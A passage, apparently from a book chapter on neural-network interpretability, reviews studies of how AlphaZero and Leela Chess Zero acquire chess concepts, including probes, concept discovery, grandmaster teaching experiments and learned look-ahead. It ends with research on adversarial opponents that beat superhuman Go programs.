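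Researchers could test the influence of human text by repeating the comparison suggested for clock arithmetic, this time leaving passages about thinking, attention or self-control out of one model's training. If that model no longer produced "damn" but still continued in Spanish while reporting French, the reaction would have come from descriptions of human thought, and the separation between continuing a text and reporting its language would have come from something else.

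## Chess knowledge in AlphaZero, which learned without human games

Claude learned from human text, so its workspace could have been copied from human thought or could have developed a similar structure independently. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, avoids this ambiguity because it started with only the rules of the game and random weights, and learned only by playing against itself. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) therefore describes it as an "ideal independent test" of whether human-like features in networks come from human data.

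### What DeepMind designed and what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries out possible continuations. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. The search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore and the values to judge the resulting positions. During training, it ran 800 simulations before each move.

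DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaZero's search and chose the layout of its network, which has 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations, followed by separate outputs for moves and value. The input lists the two players' pieces separately and always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move. AlphaZero was therefore given the distinction between "mine" and "yours" that Othello-GPT had to learn.

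Training determined the network's weights, and therefore its evaluations and move preferences. AlphaZero played games using the search, and training adjusted the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the final result of each game. The improved network then guided the search in later games. Because the search looks ahead, learning to predict its move probabilities also makes the network better at judging moves without searching.

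### Human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, without its search (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. For example, "bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own.

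The researchers recorded the network's activations for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each block, and repeated this for many saved versions of the network. A penalty on each probe's weights limited it to using few activations.

Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps into its million-step training. From then on, the probes' accuracy rose steeply across the network's early blocks and usually levelled off at about block 10. In a longer 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that from 64,000 steps onwards, probes beyond block 10 explained more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Accuracy was low on the raw input and on an untrained network, so the improvement came from training.

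The team also tried to predict the network's own evaluation from human concepts, using

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the concepts' values, the weights w show how much each one matters, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached the values that chess players conventionally give these pieces. This took about 128,000 steps. When the team used Stockfish's broader concepts, material, meaning the total worth of the pieces, became important early. King safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight from about 32,000 steps.

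Before seeing these results, Kramnik studied games between versions saved at different stages of training. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps understood the value of pieces only crudely, while the one from 32,000 steps understood it well. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games between them. In his view, later versions differed mainly in how well they understood king safety. His account agrees with the measured order, so the order is less likely to be an artefact of the formula.

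AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from human games. AlphaZero and humans probably converged on them, since a queen can reach more squares than a knight whoever is playing. But some of the correspondences reflect chess itself more than how people think. An opponent's threat of checkmate on the next move is a fact about the position that any strong player has to notice. Similarly, two good judges of who is winning will tend to agree even if they consider different things, so the correspondence with Stockfish's total score is weak evidence of shared concepts.

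The match with human concepts was also incomplete, as the probes read some pawn concepts poorly or not at all. In well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for threats and material were easiest to read in the early blocks and much harder in the later ones. The later blocks may have discarded this information after using it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe misses.

### Openings in AlphaZero's training and in human history

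McGrath and colleagues compared how AlphaZero and people came to choose White's first move. They measured the variety of moves by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each move's share of games or its probability. If all 20 possible first moves are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits.

| | Entropy in bits | Same variety as an even choice among |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 moves |
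| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 moves |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 moves |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 moves |

Early players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later generations added alternatives. AlphaZero started by trying every opening move and narrowed its choices, adopting the standard human openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. This contrast is partly inevitable, because a network with random weights spreads its choices across all moves and can only become more selective. The human record also contains only 135 games from before 1800 and comes mostly from fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's includes its earliest, unskilled play.

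Separate training runs provide better evidence that there is no single natural path. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply with the Berlin defence or by advancing the a-pawn. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability almost as high. For many years, people thought the Berlin defence was slightly worse, but Kramnik championed it and many now consider the two replies equally good. AlphaZero's preference evidently depended on chance events in training, much as the frequencies in the clock-arithmetic networks depended on their random starting weights.

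### What the probes leave uncertain

Like other probes, these do not show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose moves. They may be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept. The formula for predicting AlphaZero's evaluation has the same weakness, since the evaluation could vary with king safety without the network computing one from the other.

An intervention would help, but McGrath and colleagues explain that it is difficult in chess because changing one concept can change another. For example, if a queen under attack is also shielding its own king, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check. Researchers could edit the activations instead, as they did with the Othello board, but the edit might create a combination that no real position produces.

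The probes were also trained and tested on positions from human games. AlphaZero might represent a human concept clearly in those positions and apply a different one in positions that people rarely reach.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

The probes' accuracy levelled off halfway through the network, so the later blocks may compute things that were not on McGrath and colleagues' list. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the later layers for concepts without naming them in advance.

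1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.
2. They ran the tree search on each position and recorded the line of play it preferred and some lines it judged to be worse.
3. They looked for a direction v in the activations along which the preferred line scored higher at every step.

In mathematical terms, they made |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible while requiring

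v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations for the preferred and the worse line. Keeping the sum small leaves most entries of v at zero. (A list containing only zeros would also satisfy the condition, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum difference.) If a plan's purpose is to prevent something, the inequality points the other way.

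A direction found in this way might represent the reason for a plan or just a peculiarity of one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether it could help another network learn. They used the direction to select example positions. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose best move matched the final version's in fewer than 20 percent of those positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. Requiring a student that had not already learned the concept eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

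The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on its own games and on grandmasters' games, then found the main directions of variation in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the grandmasters', no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving less than 2 percent of the original candidates.

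People may still know a concept that passes this filter. The test compares how the same network represents two collections of games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles. Next, they studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without verbal explanation. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

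| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The published table lists the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the scores work out to a gain of 9. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But by the usual formula, 13 whole-number changes with that average and split have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with the reported error.

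Schut and colleagues describe no human control group. They used random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison for the student networks, but not for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have improved through practice, because the later puzzles happened to be easier, or because they had learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four players, including Kramnik, who already knew AlphaZero's style from the earlier research.

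A better test would give half the players examples of the concept used in the later puzzles and the other half equally surprising examples of a different concept. If only the first group improved, general practice and a greater willingness to play unusual moves could not explain the improvement.

One puzzle suggests what AlphaZero may do differently. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later make a queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

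Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but their combination in this position surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero forms its own. The examples fit this explanation, but the researchers also say it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, so a direction can be useful for teaching even if nobody can say what it represents.

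### Looking ahead without a search

Some of the probes' errors suggested that AlphaZero's network anticipates moves even without its search. McGrath and colleagues examined 12 extreme cases in which the probe's estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. In all of them, Black's queen was open to capture during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for this, because Stockfish's search continues through the exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so it helps if the network anticipates the rest. The search, which people designed, therefore seems to have influenced what the network learned.

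Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, provides more direct evidence. Its network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so researchers can change the activations for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this on puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without considering later moves. Replacing the activations on squares where future moves in that line would end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Silencing a single attention link between two squares also had a large effect on the score of the right move.

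These interventions go further than the AlphaZero probes by showing that Leela uses information about future moves. But Jenner and colleagues did not work out the algorithm. They also studied only one line of play at a time, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended earlier research and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several lines, although its behaviour varies greatly from position to position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's attention and MLP modules with more readable approximations. They traced tactical considerations that they could check on the board, and report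 that the network reasons about them in parallel, which they connect to the design of its output stage. A person would more likely work through the lines one at a time, so Leela's steps may not match a grandmaster's even when both look ahead.

Even when the network finds a move by looking ahead, it may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead fails or something else overrides it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors, the network's general move preferences, override the look-ahead. Similarly, when Llama gave wrong answers about months, it had often added correctly first.

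### Losing to bad Go

Superhuman Go programs can lose to opponents that do not play Go well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, a leading program that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with tree search. These opponents won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, though a competent human player should have little trouble beating them. The same strategy beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

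The best-known version is the "cyclic" attack, in which the program misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe. Training KataGo against such attacks did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, including a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents, most of which found other versions of the cyclic attack.

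*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a similar gap in a chess transformer that did not learn by self-play. The model has a rating of 2,750 in standard chess, the level of the world's best players. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, its play drops close to amateur level. A grandmaster in Chess960 would lose the benefit of memorised openings but would still know how to attack a king.

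Such failures can help distinguish a human concept from a network's rough substitute for it. The two give the same answer in most positions, so a probe on ordinary games may read either one equally well, but they can give different answers in an unusual position. The failures do not identify the mechanism, though. People may also have blind spots of their own, but nobody can look for them by training an opponent against one person over millions of games, just as nobody can compute metamers for a human brain.

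Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by training a probe on ordinary Go positions to read whether a group of stones is safe, then applying it while KataGo is losing to a cyclic attack. If the probe indicates that the doomed group is safe, the network's concept of safety probably differs from the human one. If it indicates danger, the network has detected the threat, and the fault lies in how it turns this information into a move.
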